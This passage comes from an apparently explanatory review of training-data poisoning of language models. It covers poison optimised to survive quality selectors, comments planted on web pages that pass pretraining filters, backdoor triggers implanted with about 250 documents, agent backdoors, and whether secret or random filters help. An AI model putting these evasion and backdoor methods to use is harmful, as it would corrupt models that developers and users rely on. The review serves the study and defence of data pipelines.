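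Li and colleagues used two sets of harmless-looking records, Bi-Anchor and Self-Inf-N, both drawn from Dolly, a public collection of requests with answers written by people. Earlier researchers had developed ways to find ordinary records that happen to weaken a model's safety training, even though nobody wrote them as an attack. Li and colleagues mixed 100 records of one type with 1,900 clean ones and used DataMan, a model that rates text quality, to remove the lowest-scoring records.

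The table gives the results for Llama2-7B-Chat. The harm score is the average rating, from 1 to 5, that GPT-4o-mini gave to the model's answers to 330 harmful requests. The score was 1.13 before any fine-tuning. Enrichment is calculated from the reported survival rates as E = S_p / b.

| Added data | Kept after 10% removal | Kept after 50% removal | Kept after 90% removal | Enrichment after 90% removal | Harm score after 90% removal |
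|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 1.65 |
| Overtly harmful | 30% | 6% | 0% | 0 | 1.87 |
| Harmless-looking (Bi-Anchor) | 95% | 88% | 32% | 3.2 | 1.89 |
| Harmless-looking (Self-Inf-N) | 98% | 83% | 39% | 3.9 | 2.05 |
| Optimised for quality and harm | 100% | 100% | 91% | 9.1 | 3.30 |

Quality selection works well against overtly harmful data here. Removing 10% of the pool eliminated 70% of the harmful data, and after stricter selection the model's harm score was far below the 4.42 it reached with no selection. But the result varies by selector. In another test, Superfiltering discarded benign records faster than harmful ones, so the share of harmful data rose.

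Most of the harmless-looking records survived until the selector became very strict. Even then they survived at a higher rate than the average record, with an enrichment factor above 3, although nobody had adapted them to the selector. They did little measurable damage at that point. The model trained with Bi-Anchor records scored 1.89, while the model whose overtly harmful records had all been removed scored 1.87, so the difference may reflect only chance or small differences in the clean data. After 90% removal, the other two models' scores with harmless-looking data were also close to their scores with clean data.

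Li and colleagues then optimised records to rate highly for quality while still weakening the model's safety. When the selector removed 90% of the pool, at least 91% of the optimised versions of harmful records survived on all three models. On Llama2, these versions made up 5% of the data before selection and 45% afterwards.

Selection made this poison more damaging on Llama2, raising the harm score from 2.55 to 3.30, but barely changed the score on the other two models. Selection also made clean fine-tuning safer, presumably because the model trained on far less data, so it is fairer to compare each poisoned model with one trained on equally filtered clean data. By that comparison, selection increased the extra harm from the poison on all three models, from 0.30 to 1.65 points on Llama2, from 1.20 to 2.28 on Llama3 and from 1.22 to 1.74 on Qwen2.

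The paper proves that a quality cutoff cannot cleanly separate such records from good data. Suppose an attacker starts with ordinary records and alters them without changing any record's quality score by more than δ. For any cutoff c, the share of poisoned records that pass is at least the share of ordinary records that score c + δ or more. If the cutoff is 4, δ is 0.5 and 30% of ordinary records score at least 4.5, then at least 30% of the poisoned records pass. Raising the cutoff lowers this guaranteed minimum but also discards more good records.

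A content check would not necessarily catch the poison that selectors miss. LlamaGuard, a model that flags unsafe text, flagged 87 of the 100 overtly harmful records, but only 7 of the 100 optimised ones and none of the harmless-looking ones.

### How closely the experiments match a real attack

Both studies are preprints from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to repeat them. In both, the attacker supplies a large share of a small pool. A supplier needs 500 records to make up 9% of a pool of 5,500, but would need about 100,000 to reach the same share of a pool of 1.1 million. The low-rate tests suggest that selection would still concentrate poison that made up a smaller share of the pool, but Ren and colleagues did not train models to measure its effect.

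Their supplier also has a faithful copy of the selector. This is realistic if the developer uses a published method with a public scoring model, but not if the developer keeps the selector private and gives suppliers little feedback. Li and colleagues provide some evidence that an exact copy is not essential. They optimised their poison against DataMan, and it also survived two other selectors, QuRater and DEITA, much better than their unoptimised poison did. However, all three selectors reward text quality, so this is weak evidence about selectors that reward something else, such as IFD or LESS.

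Ren's attacks may also have been helped by the use of LoRA for all the fine-tuning in that study. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In *PoisonForge*, the attack succeeded an average of 43.1% of the time with LoRA but only 4.7% when Sun and colleagues trained all the parameters. Developers who train the full model might therefore see weaker effects than Ren and colleagues did, but they could not rely on this, because Li and colleagues trained all the parameters in their main experiments and the optimised poison still worked.

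The harm scores are inexact, since they vary with which model judges the answers. When Li and colleagues had five models judge the same 330 answers, the average score ranged from 3.17 to 3.58. This 0.41-point spread is larger than some of the differences between types of poison, but much smaller than the 1.65-point gap between optimised poison and clean data on Llama2.

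## Can planted text survive the filters used in pretraining?

A pretraining filter evaluates whole web pages, while an instruction selector evaluates short records that a supplier has written in full. An attacker who leaves a comment under someone else's article controls only a few lines of the page, so whether the page enters training depends mostly on text the attacker did not write.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia

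In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues argued that outsiders could cheaply alter the datasets behind large models, for example by buying expired domains. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), about $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the image dataset LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

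The other route was to edit Wikipedia. An attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of its tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining collection, according to the summary in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

Carlini and colleagues did not test whether the altered text survived extraction and quality filtering. Wikipedia is also a narrow target, supplying only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues studied ordinary web pages instead and introduced HalfLife, a method for estimating how much planted text reaches a training set.

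### From a comment to the training set

HalfLife multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters).

To estimate the first, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They did not post anything on real websites. Instead, they took archived copies of pages and replaced existing comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of these. The Dolma 3 filters then kept 5.5% of the pages, so the result is

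0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a simple backdoor. If 0.13% of attempted pages are admitted, an attacker would have to attempt roughly 190,000 to get 250 through. The table tracks those attempts through the pipeline.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages attempted | – | 190,000 |
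| Page has comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 4,645 |
| Page passes the general rules | 28.8% | 1,338 |
| Page passes the language checks | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 255 |

Most attempts fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who could recognise suitable pages in advance would need only about 6,500 of them.

Other assumptions make the estimate too favourable to the attacker. A page with comments may not accept new ones from strangers. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 (23%) let people post without creating an account. If the attacker could use only pages like these, the number of attempts would rise to about 820,000. Moderators and spam filters would also delete some of the comments, and the simulation could not measure how many.

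Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. An attacker would have to try every page in the archive to reach that number, so the comparison shows how much could be poisoned rather than how much poison to expect.

How the text gets onto the page also matters. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages and found no text advertisements, because most slots stay empty until a browser loads the page. Even when they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, the text they could extract from the slots included nothing written by an advertiser. An attacker who bought advertising space would therefore have failed before any filter was applied.

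### Why better wording did not help

Graf and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could do better by tailoring comments to the filter. They gave GPT-4.1 a goal, such as spreading a false scientific claim, and had it write a comment likely to pass. They placed the comment in a simulated page, ran the page through the pipeline and returned the result to the model, which used it to guide the next attempt. Survival did not rise significantly over successive rounds, even though the attacker was working with the actual public filter rather than an imperfect proxy.

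This is the most direct test so far of whether knowing about a pretraining filter helps a poisoner, and it showed no measurable benefit. Graf and colleagues do not explain why, but their other results suggest several reasons.

Rewriting the planted comments could have improved their pass rate only a little, since pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones. Even if rewriting had made the planted comments as acceptable to the filters as natural ones, the attacker would have had to attempt about 142,000 pages, down from 190,000.

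In most cases, the rest of the page probably determines whether a planted comment survives the filters. Several of the general rules concern the page's address, its length and how much text it repeats, which a short comment can barely change. The quality classifier is a fastText model, which averages the contributions of all the words in a text, so a 38-word comment on a 1,000-word page supplies less than 4% of the average.

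The cutoff can also be very lenient. In one example that the researchers print, a page with a planted falsehood passed with a score of 0.0030, about 300 times the cutoff of 0.000010 for its topic. Better wording could not have improved that outcome. Other pages must have scored far lower, since 53% of those that reached the classifier failed it, and a page that scores below such a low cutoff probably needs more than a better comment to pass.

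The result therefore provides little evidence about attackers who control whole pages. It also doesn't cover attackers who choose their pages carefully, because Graf and colleagues sampled pages from the whole crawl.

### Rewording whole pages

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, took 100,000 random texts from FineWeb, a public web dataset, and had a 72-billion-parameter language model rewrite each one in full in the style of a Wikipedia article. They told the model to keep the information and change only its presentation. They then scored both versions with three classifiers that rate educational value from 0 to 5.

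| Classifier | Average rise after rewording | Average score of originals | Average score of reworded texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 0.43 | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 0.41 | 1.18 | 1.59 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.30 | 1.19 | 1.49 |

With a cutoff of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of the documents were rejected before rewording and accepted after it, depending on the classifier. The paper's abstract gives the 7% figure for FineWeb-Edu, but the main text gives it for NemoCurator Mixtral and reports 6% for FineWeb-Edu. With a stricter cutoff of 4, about 1% of the documents passed FineWeb-Edu only after rewording. In a further test with 20,000 documents from each of 26 subject areas, rewording raised the average score in every area.

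Part of the problem came from the classifiers' training data. Developers had a large language model score web pages, then trained a much smaller model to predict those scores. When three people independently scored 100 documents by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the large model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked documents whose scores changed most after rewording, so the gap on typical pages may be smaller.

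Their result is compatible with the failure to improve comments, because they changed every sentence that the classifier read, and their cutoff of 3 was well above the average score, which left many texts room to rise. These classifiers read at most 512 tokens at a time. If a developer gives the classifier only the start of a long page, a comment at the bottom will not affect the score.

However, a rise of 0.3 to 0.4 points is modest, and the filter's decision stayed the same for more than nine in ten documents. The texts were not poisoned, so the rewording did not have to preserve a payload that might lower the score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also acknowledge that automatic rewording introduces errors, so some of the change may reflect altered content. They measured whether the filter admitted the reworded texts, but did not train models on them to see what effect they would have.

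### Text already planted on the web

Some website owners who object to AI training already serve generated text to crawlers. Tarpits trap a crawler in an endless maze of meaningless pages to waste its time, while data-poisoning services supply normal-looking text and code with deliberate errors. Zhang and colleagues tracked the output of three such tools, which gave them evidence from real web addresses that the HalfLife simulation could not provide.

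Common Crawl stored output from three of eight addresses that people had publicly described as serving generated content, a total of 564 distinct documents in the first half of 2026. The other five contributed nothing, in some cases because they blocked AI crawlers or built the page only in the visitor's browser.

The researchers then rebuilt three text pipelines and tested fresh output from the tools. The table compares the survival rates of this output and real text.

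| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose from the poisoning service | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Tarpit pages imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The same prose survived 500 times as often in C4 as in DCLM. An estimate from one pipeline, such as HalfLife's 5.5%, could therefore be far off for another developer's pipeline.

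Text from the poisoning service appears to pass FineWeb and C4 more often than ordinary web pages do, but only 28.1% of the ordinary pages were in English. If all the survivors were English, about 31% of the English pages passed FineWeb and 54% passed C4. On that assumption, FineWeb admitted the poisoned prose less than half as often as ordinary English text. However, most of the removals came from a rule that most words must contain a letter, which is not a test for poisoning and removed an even larger share of the genuine technical documentation.

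Filtering removed little of the program code. Zhang and colleagues ran the service's code through the filtering rules used for StarCoder2, a family of code models. The rules kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of real code from public repositories. Human reviewers found defects in 66.5% of a sample before filtering and in 65.2% of the part that passed. To reach these filters in practice, somebody would first have to upload the code to a public repository, where the StarCoder2 developers collected theirs.

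Formatting greatly affected whether text passed the filters. The researchers rebuilt a tarpit whose pages passed FineWeb's filters 91.9% of the time. Removing the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs reduced this to 16.4%, although the text was equally meaningless either way.

Learned quality classifiers did no better at recognising false content. Alone, the DCLM classifier put 42.6% of the service's prose above the cutoff, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. The full DCLM pipeline still rejected nearly all of that prose, so its other stages must have caused most of the rejections.

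Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a released dataset, and found one planted page. The documents came from two crawls that had captured 36 pages of the same tarpit. Their rebuilt pipeline had kept 3.0% of that tarpit's archived pages, and at that rate about one of the 36 would pass the filters. The sample is very small, but this is the only case here in which researchers could compare a predicted survival rate with a real dataset.

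### Rewriting the web before training

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this rewriting affects four kinds of poison. They planted each kind in at least 250 documents that had passed the quality filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the documents paragraph by paragraph.

| Poison | What had to survive | Documents in which it did |
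|---|---|---|
| Claims that one company or product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |
| Harmful answers behind a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Repetition of the user's instructions | The repeated text | 1.0% |
| Random characters | The random characters | 1.2% |

Paraphrasing keeps a sentence's meaning but changes its exact wording, so it removes poison that depends on particular strings. The harmful answers survived in 70.0% of documents, but a model cannot learn to connect them to a trigger that is no longer in the text. A backdoor of this kind would usually fail, though the developer would still be training on harmful text.

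Claims are much harder to remove by rewriting. If the developer rewrites every page, the attacker needs about 285,000 attempts to get 250 claims into training, compared with 190,000 without rewriting. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz note that developers have usually rewritten text after filtering it. Rewriting before filtering might help the remaining poison pass the filter, because Wikipedia-style rewording raises quality scores.

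### How many documents are enough

The target of 250 documents comes from experiments by Souly and colleagues, which were the largest set of pretraining experiments on poisoning when they were published. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed instead.

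The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the output had visibly broken down.

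The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Two other behaviours followed a similar pattern. The researchers taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, and they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests. For the Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

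The figure of 250 documents cannot easily be applied to comments. Souly and colleagues placed their documents directly in the training data, where no filter could reject the gibberish. Their documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50. Matching their total amount of poisoned text would take 8,400 admitted comments, or attempts on more than 6 million pages. Nobody has established whether the number of documents or the amount of text matters more when the documents are this short.

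More complicated behaviour may also require more poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues trained models to act as software agents and used poisoned pretraining documents to make them carry out a harmful action when a trigger appeared. With roughly 500,000 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens, a 4-billion-parameter model carried out the action at least once in 32 tries on 20.0% of test prompts. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiments, the figure was 1.4%. Each result comes from a single training run. Hu and colleagues also tested their models after all the training that followed pretraining, while Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish backdoor at the end of pretraining.

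When a model sees the poison also seems to matter. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poison depends on how far training has progressed and on model size. In the language-switching experiments, the backdoor gradually weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data.

### What admitted comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues tested their poison's effect separately from whether it survives filtering. They trained five models on web text with fixed amounts of poison that favoured one of two rival companies or products, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then gave each model pairs of new statements, identical except that the names were swapped, and checked which one it assigned a higher probability. They repeated the test after instruction-tuning the models on clean data.

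The table shows how many percentage points more often each poisoned model preferred the attacker's choice than a clean model of the same size did. The percentages at the top are the poison's share of the pretraining tokens.

| Parameters | 0.001%, before tuning | 0.001%, after tuning | 0.1%, before tuning | 0.1%, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
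| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, even the smallest share of poison had a clear effect on the larger models. The largest model trained on 20 times as many tokens as the smallest, so at a rate of 0.001% its training data also contained 20 times as much poison. The result therefore does not show that larger models were more easily affected by the same amount of poison, and it fits the idea that the absolute amount matters more than the percentage.

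Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model retained about 40% of its shift and the largest about 14%. The two largest models retained a shift of at most 2.8 points in any of the poison formats tested. A shift that small is weak evidence of a lasting preference, because the test had only 20 held-out items for each of three rival pairs.

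The poison in the table imitated a conversation, with user and assistant labels that a filter could easily detect. Graf and colleagues also tried plain text without labels. Before tuning, it shifted the largest model by 18.2 points, almost as much as the labeled text did. After tuning, the effect was gone, with a difference of −0.3 points from the clean model.

The amounts of poison were large relative to the HalfLife estimate. For the largest model, 0.001% of the training data is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try to plant comments on nearly 8 million pages, and the effect mostly disappeared after tuning.

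Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend in their agents, with larger models more vulnerable. They used a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, with 0.1% poison, and measured the share of prompts that produced the harmful action at least once in 32 tries. After instruction tuning and two further stages of clean training, that share was 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for one with 4 billion.

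The trigger may explain the difference. Instruction tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, which is where a general preference for one company would appear. Training on clean examples that never contain a backdoor's trigger may do little to remove the backdoor. The two studies also used different models, training data and measures of success, and neither compared a preference with a backdoor under the same conditions.

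## Does it help to keep the filter secret or random?

The attacker who tailored comments to the Dolma 3 filters could test drafts against them because the developers had published the filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* assumes that any attacker can run released filtering tools while writing poison. Keeping a filter secret would leave attackers without a copy to test against, but it would also have stopped Graf and colleagues from finding out how much planted text gets through.

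At best, secrecy reduces the survival rate of tailored poison to that of untailored poison. It would not have helped against the planted comments, because tailoring made no measurable difference to their survival. It could have helped far more against the refusal records that Ren and colleagues tested on LESS, where tailoring nearly tripled the survival rate.

### What a developer can withhold

A developer can publish some parts of a filter and withhold others, and each part helps the attacker in a different way.

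| Withheld | What it makes harder | How an attacker might manage | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Building a proxy | Guess from published pipelines | The chance to judge whether the approach is sound |
| Trained weights | Testing drafts | Use a similar model | The ability to rerun the filter |
| Scores for each document | Learning the rule from examples | Use accept-or-reject decisions | The ability to study borderline cases |
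| Cutoff | Deciding how far to push a draft | Leave a safety margin | An exact copy of the selection |
| Selection mask | Observing the filter's choices | Plant marked examples and query the model | The ability to search the data for poison |
| Random seed | Predicting this release's choices | Write text for several possible outcomes | An exact copy of the selection |

None of these secrets weakens poison that gets through.

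Open projects keep little about their filters secret. Graf and colleagues could run the Dolma 3 quality classifier and apply its cutoff for each topic. Outsiders have rebuilt the FineWeb and DCLM pipelines, and the released FineWeb dataset shows approximately which documents were selected. Wahdany and colleagues say that some releases include quality scores, as one from Together Computer did in 2023, and that firms selling data curation exchange scores and selected subsets with other organisations. Closed developers, such as the makers of Llama 3 and Mixtral, withhold nearly all of this information.

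Keeping a filter's weights secret may not help much if its method is public. Ren's supplier did as well using a smaller proxy model as using the victim's own scoring model, although a proxy from a different model family might do worse. The supplier didn't know the cutoff either, but could still submit the best of several drafts.

Hiding the filter's scores helps more. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 20 times as many queries to copy a simple linear model when they saw only its decisions, not its scores. Hiding the filter's method may help even more, but Ren and colleagues did not test a supplier who was unaware of it.

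### Attacks on an unknown defence

An attacker can also write poison that looks ordinary by many standards at once. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) tests this on models that predict numbers. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and the same attack got past several defences. According to the paper, an attacker who knew the defence might do more damage. Keeping the defence secret may therefore weaken an attack without stopping it.

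Outside researchers with access to public filters have found flaws that a developer might have missed. They found that rewording text in the style of Wikipedia raises its quality score, and that the punctuation at the end of a paragraph can determine whether a meaningless page passes. They could also search FineWeb for planted pages, which outsiders can't do with a private dataset. Attackers can also read about a published flaw, so the benefit depends on whether the developer fixes the filter before the next release.

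*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) describes a selector that does not depend on secrecy. It relies on models being less uncertain about poisoned examples than about clean ones. An attacker who knows this can give some of the poisoned examples random labels, which makes them harder to learn. When 10% of the poisoned examples had random labels, the selector still consistently reduced the backdoor's success rate. Relabelling also weakens the attack, because the relabelled examples no longer teach the backdoor.

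The other defence, CONCERT, uses two selectors chosen by a public rule. Ren and colleagues, who proposed it, therefore let the supplier rank drafts by its exact combined score. CONCERT admitted no insecure code, even when the supplier chose from 32 drafts per request. For false facts, the same tactic raised enrichment only from 0.44 to 0.56, compared with 1.64 for the original selector alone. However, the supplier chose among drafts from an unchanged generator, and might do better by writing new ones to suit both selectors.

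### A public method with a secret key

Cryptographers try to keep as little secret as possible. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests* (Cheng, Chu and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to poisoned training data.

They start with the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one set of numbers tend to be higher than those in another. A developer could use it to compare new data with a trusted sample, but an attacker who knows the test can easily evade it. Suppose the trusted values cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 3, and the attacker submits only the values −15 and 15, in equal numbers. Half the poison lies below nearly all the trusted values and half lies above them, so neither set tends to be higher. With a million values in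 each set, the test gave a p-value of 0.99, which is no sign of a difference.

The keyed version first puts both sets through a secret formula. If the formula squares each number, −15 and 15 both become 225, while nearly all the trusted values stay below 100, so the test detects the poison. If the formula cubes each number, the poison becomes −3,375 and 3,375, which still balance, so it passes. The developer therefore uses several random polynomials, changes them before every test and combines the results.

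Cheng and colleagues tried this with nine secret polynomials and sets of 50 numbers, placing the poison at four distances from the centre. Over 1,000 runs at each distance, the combined p-values for poisoned data stayed close to zero, while honest data seemed largely unaffected. The polynomials had a degree of at most 4 and coefficients of −1, 0 or 1. Because adding a constant or reversing every sign does not affect the test, there were only 39 distinct polynomials to draw from, and an attacker could plan for all of them. A real system would need many more polynomials to choose from.

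The method would also be hard to apply to text. The developer would need a trusted sample and a useful way to turn each document into a number. The test measures a whole batch at once, so 250 poisoned pages among a million would barely change the result.

A key can also leak through its effects on the trained model. Cheng and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot test the model until training ends. An attacker who can alternate between submitting data and testing the model may work out which poison the developer accepted. Changing the key between releases would make those observations less useful.

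### Drawing the filter at random

Randomness can help even when the attacker knows all the possible filters. In the earlier baking example, a filter that allows recipes up to 20 minutes from the average lets the attacker raise that average by 0.6 minutes. A limit of 10 minutes reduces this to 0.3 minutes, but also removes good recipes for flatbread and fruit cake.

Suppose the developer tosses a coin to choose the limit. Poison 20 minutes from the average passes half the time, so its average effect is 0.3 minutes. Poison 10 minutes from the average always passes, and its effect is also 0.3 minutes. The coin toss therefore keeps the average damage as low as the strict filter does, and it keeps the flatbread and fruit cake half the time. *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) reaches the same general conclusion for filters of this kind, that the defender's best strategy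 mixes at least two limits.

The average can be misleading, though. In the example, an attacker who aims for the larger effect achieves all of it half the time, and a developer who trains one model makes the random choice only once.

The same reasoning applies to different types of filter. Suppose a developer picks one of five dissimilar filters at random for each release, and each poisoned document can pass only one of them. If an attacker writes 250 documents for one filter, there is a 20% chance that all of them get in and an 80% chance that none do. But an attacker who writes 250 documents for each of the five filters will always get 250 in. Random selection makes the attacker write five times as many documents but does not prevent the attack.

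The next table shows what happens if the text passes more than one filter, or if the developer repeats the draw. The last column gives the result if the developer draws two different filters and requires the text to pass both.

| Filters the text can pass | Survives one draw | Survives at least once in five draws | Survives two filters together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 67% | 0% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 92% | 10% |
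| 3 of 5 | 60% | 99% | 30% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | over 99.9% | 60% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Koh and colleagues designed their poison to pass five filters at once, so choosing among those filters at random would not have stopped it. IFD and DEITA each kept 54% of Ren's false facts, while AlpaGasus kept 3% and LESS kept 1%, so a random choice among these four selectors would keep 28% on average. At a 15% budget, that is an enrichment factor of almost 1.9, so the poison would still make up a larger share of the data after selection than before. Always using LESS would be much safer against the false facts, but not against refusals.

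Choosing the filter at random may also lower data quality if some of the filters are worse than others. When Ren and colleagues replaced DEITA with a dissimilar selector, the new selection kept 51% of DEITA's high-value clean records in the false-fact experiment and 60% in the code experiment. Those records were high-value by DEITA's standard, so the percentages show how much the training data would change between draws but don't measure any loss of quality.

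### When randomness helps the attacker

Researchers disagree about how much randomness helps. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, added it both when training spam and intrusion detectors and when using them, and found that they became harder to evade. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that an attacker can simply keep trying. If a random filter rejects a text with probability p each time, it rejects the text N times in a row with probability

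p^N.

If a randomized filter has an 80% chance of rejecting a text on each independent attempt, the chance that it rejects the text every time falls to 33% after five attempts and 11% after ten. A fixed filter that rejects the text once will reject it every time.

Lucas and colleagues demonstrated the effect on an image classifier that takes a majority vote over randomly altered copies of each picture. As the number of attempts grew, the random version became less robust than one that always used the same alterations. They also found that most of the protection in three randomised defences came from parts of the design other than the randomness. In the least favourable case, a fixed version classified 67% of attacked images correctly, compared with 88% for the random one. Alternating between two noise patterns raised the fixed version's 67% to 83%.

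These experiments concern finished classifiers, which an attacker can query thousands of times. A training pipeline may run only a few times a year, and deduplication limits the value of submitting many copies. But a planted page can stay online and enter one crawl after another, so it gets another chance to pass a randomized filter each time.

Randomness also makes a defence harder to evaluate. With a fixed filter, a tester can search for inputs that get through, but a random filter may reject a dangerous text in the test and admit it later. A developer can reduce this problem by drawing the random seed after the candidate pool closes and publishing it with the finished dataset. Outsiders could then repeat the selection exactly, and the attacker would learn the seed too late to use it, as long as the next release has a new one.

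In one theoretical setting, randomness helps even if the attacker sees the random choices in advance. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, study an attacker who alters a small share of the training data to cause an error on one chosen example. In their illustration, a learner must predict a coin toss from earlier tosses. Suppose 505 of 1,000 tosses were heads and the learner always predicts the more common result. The attacker can then switch the prediction to tails by changing six heads to tails.

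Now suppose the learner draws a threshold at random between 45% and 55%, and predicts heads only if the share of heads exceeds it. Changing six tosses lowers the share from 50.5% to 49.9%, which alters the prediction only if the threshold lies between those two figures, as it does in 6% of draws. An attacker who sees the threshold knows whether the attack will work, but it works no more often. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that any guarantee available with a hidden seed is also available with a visible one.

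A filter's cutoff does not have this property, because someone who sees the cutoff before writing a text can write one that scores above it, while the coin attacker can change only a few tosses. The theorem supports using randomness in training, where randomness limits the effect of poisoned examples that pass the filter, but it gives no reason to publish a filter's seed early.

### Noise that protects the private examples

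Differentially private curation uses randomness for another purpose, to hide which private records guided the selection. The strength of this privacy protection depends on a number called ε. Roughly, adding or removing one private record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise.

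For nearest-neighbour selection, Wahdany and colleagues add random noise to the similarity between each public image and each private target, then take the highest result as the score. The standard deviation of the noise is

σ = (2 / ε) × √(2 ln(1.25 / δ)),

which comes to about 9.7 / ε for the δ of 0.00001 that they used. For TRAK, they cap the length of each target's gradient so that no single record can dominate, average the gradients and add noise to the average.

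The table shows how often the attacks on scores described earlier identified a real target while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The tests used 1,000 CIFAR-10 targets. Guessing would identify 1% of the real targets.

| ε | Noise on each similarity (σ) | Targets identified, nearest neighbour | Targets identified, TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 98.4% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 85.9% | 100% |
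| 100 | 0.10 | 5.4% | 33.2% |
| 10 | 0.97 | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 1.1% | 1.3% |

At an ε of 100, the formal guarantee means almost nothing, because e^100 has 44 digits. The fall from 98.4% to 5.4% therefore shows only that one attack failed. Wahdany and colleagues fitted that attack to scores without noise, so an attacker who allowed for the noise might do better.

An ε of 10 brings both attacks close to random guessing, but the noise could ruin nearest-neighbour selection. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.97, while similarities cannot exceed 1. If two public images have similarities of 0.90 and 0.40 to the only target, the noise would rank the worse match first about 36% of the time. At an ε of 100, that would almost never happen. Wahdany and colleagues did not measure how well models perform after training on the noisy selections, and they leave the trade-off between privacy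 and usefulness to future work.

Comparing each public image with the average of the targets needs much less noise than the nearest-neighbour version. With 1,000 targets, the formula gives a thousandth as much noise for each number in the average. Noise added once to the average also protects every score computed from it. The nearest-neighbour version uses the private targets again for each new score, and the formula does not account for the number of public images. But the average of a varied collection may not be useful. A hospital with scans of both lungs and knees might select images that resemble neither.

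Outsiders can inspect the method and check the noise formula, but they cannot reproduce the exact selection without the random seed. The developer must keep the seed secret permanently, because anyone who had it could subtract the noise and recover the original scores.

The noise also doesn't hide the filter's general rule. If all the hospital's private scans show chests, the selected public images will mostly show chests too, unless the noise is strong enough to spoil the selection. Differential privacy makes it hard to tell whether one patient's scan was in the collection, but a poisoner only needs to know that the filter favors chest images.

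## How can crafted samples be detected or kept out?

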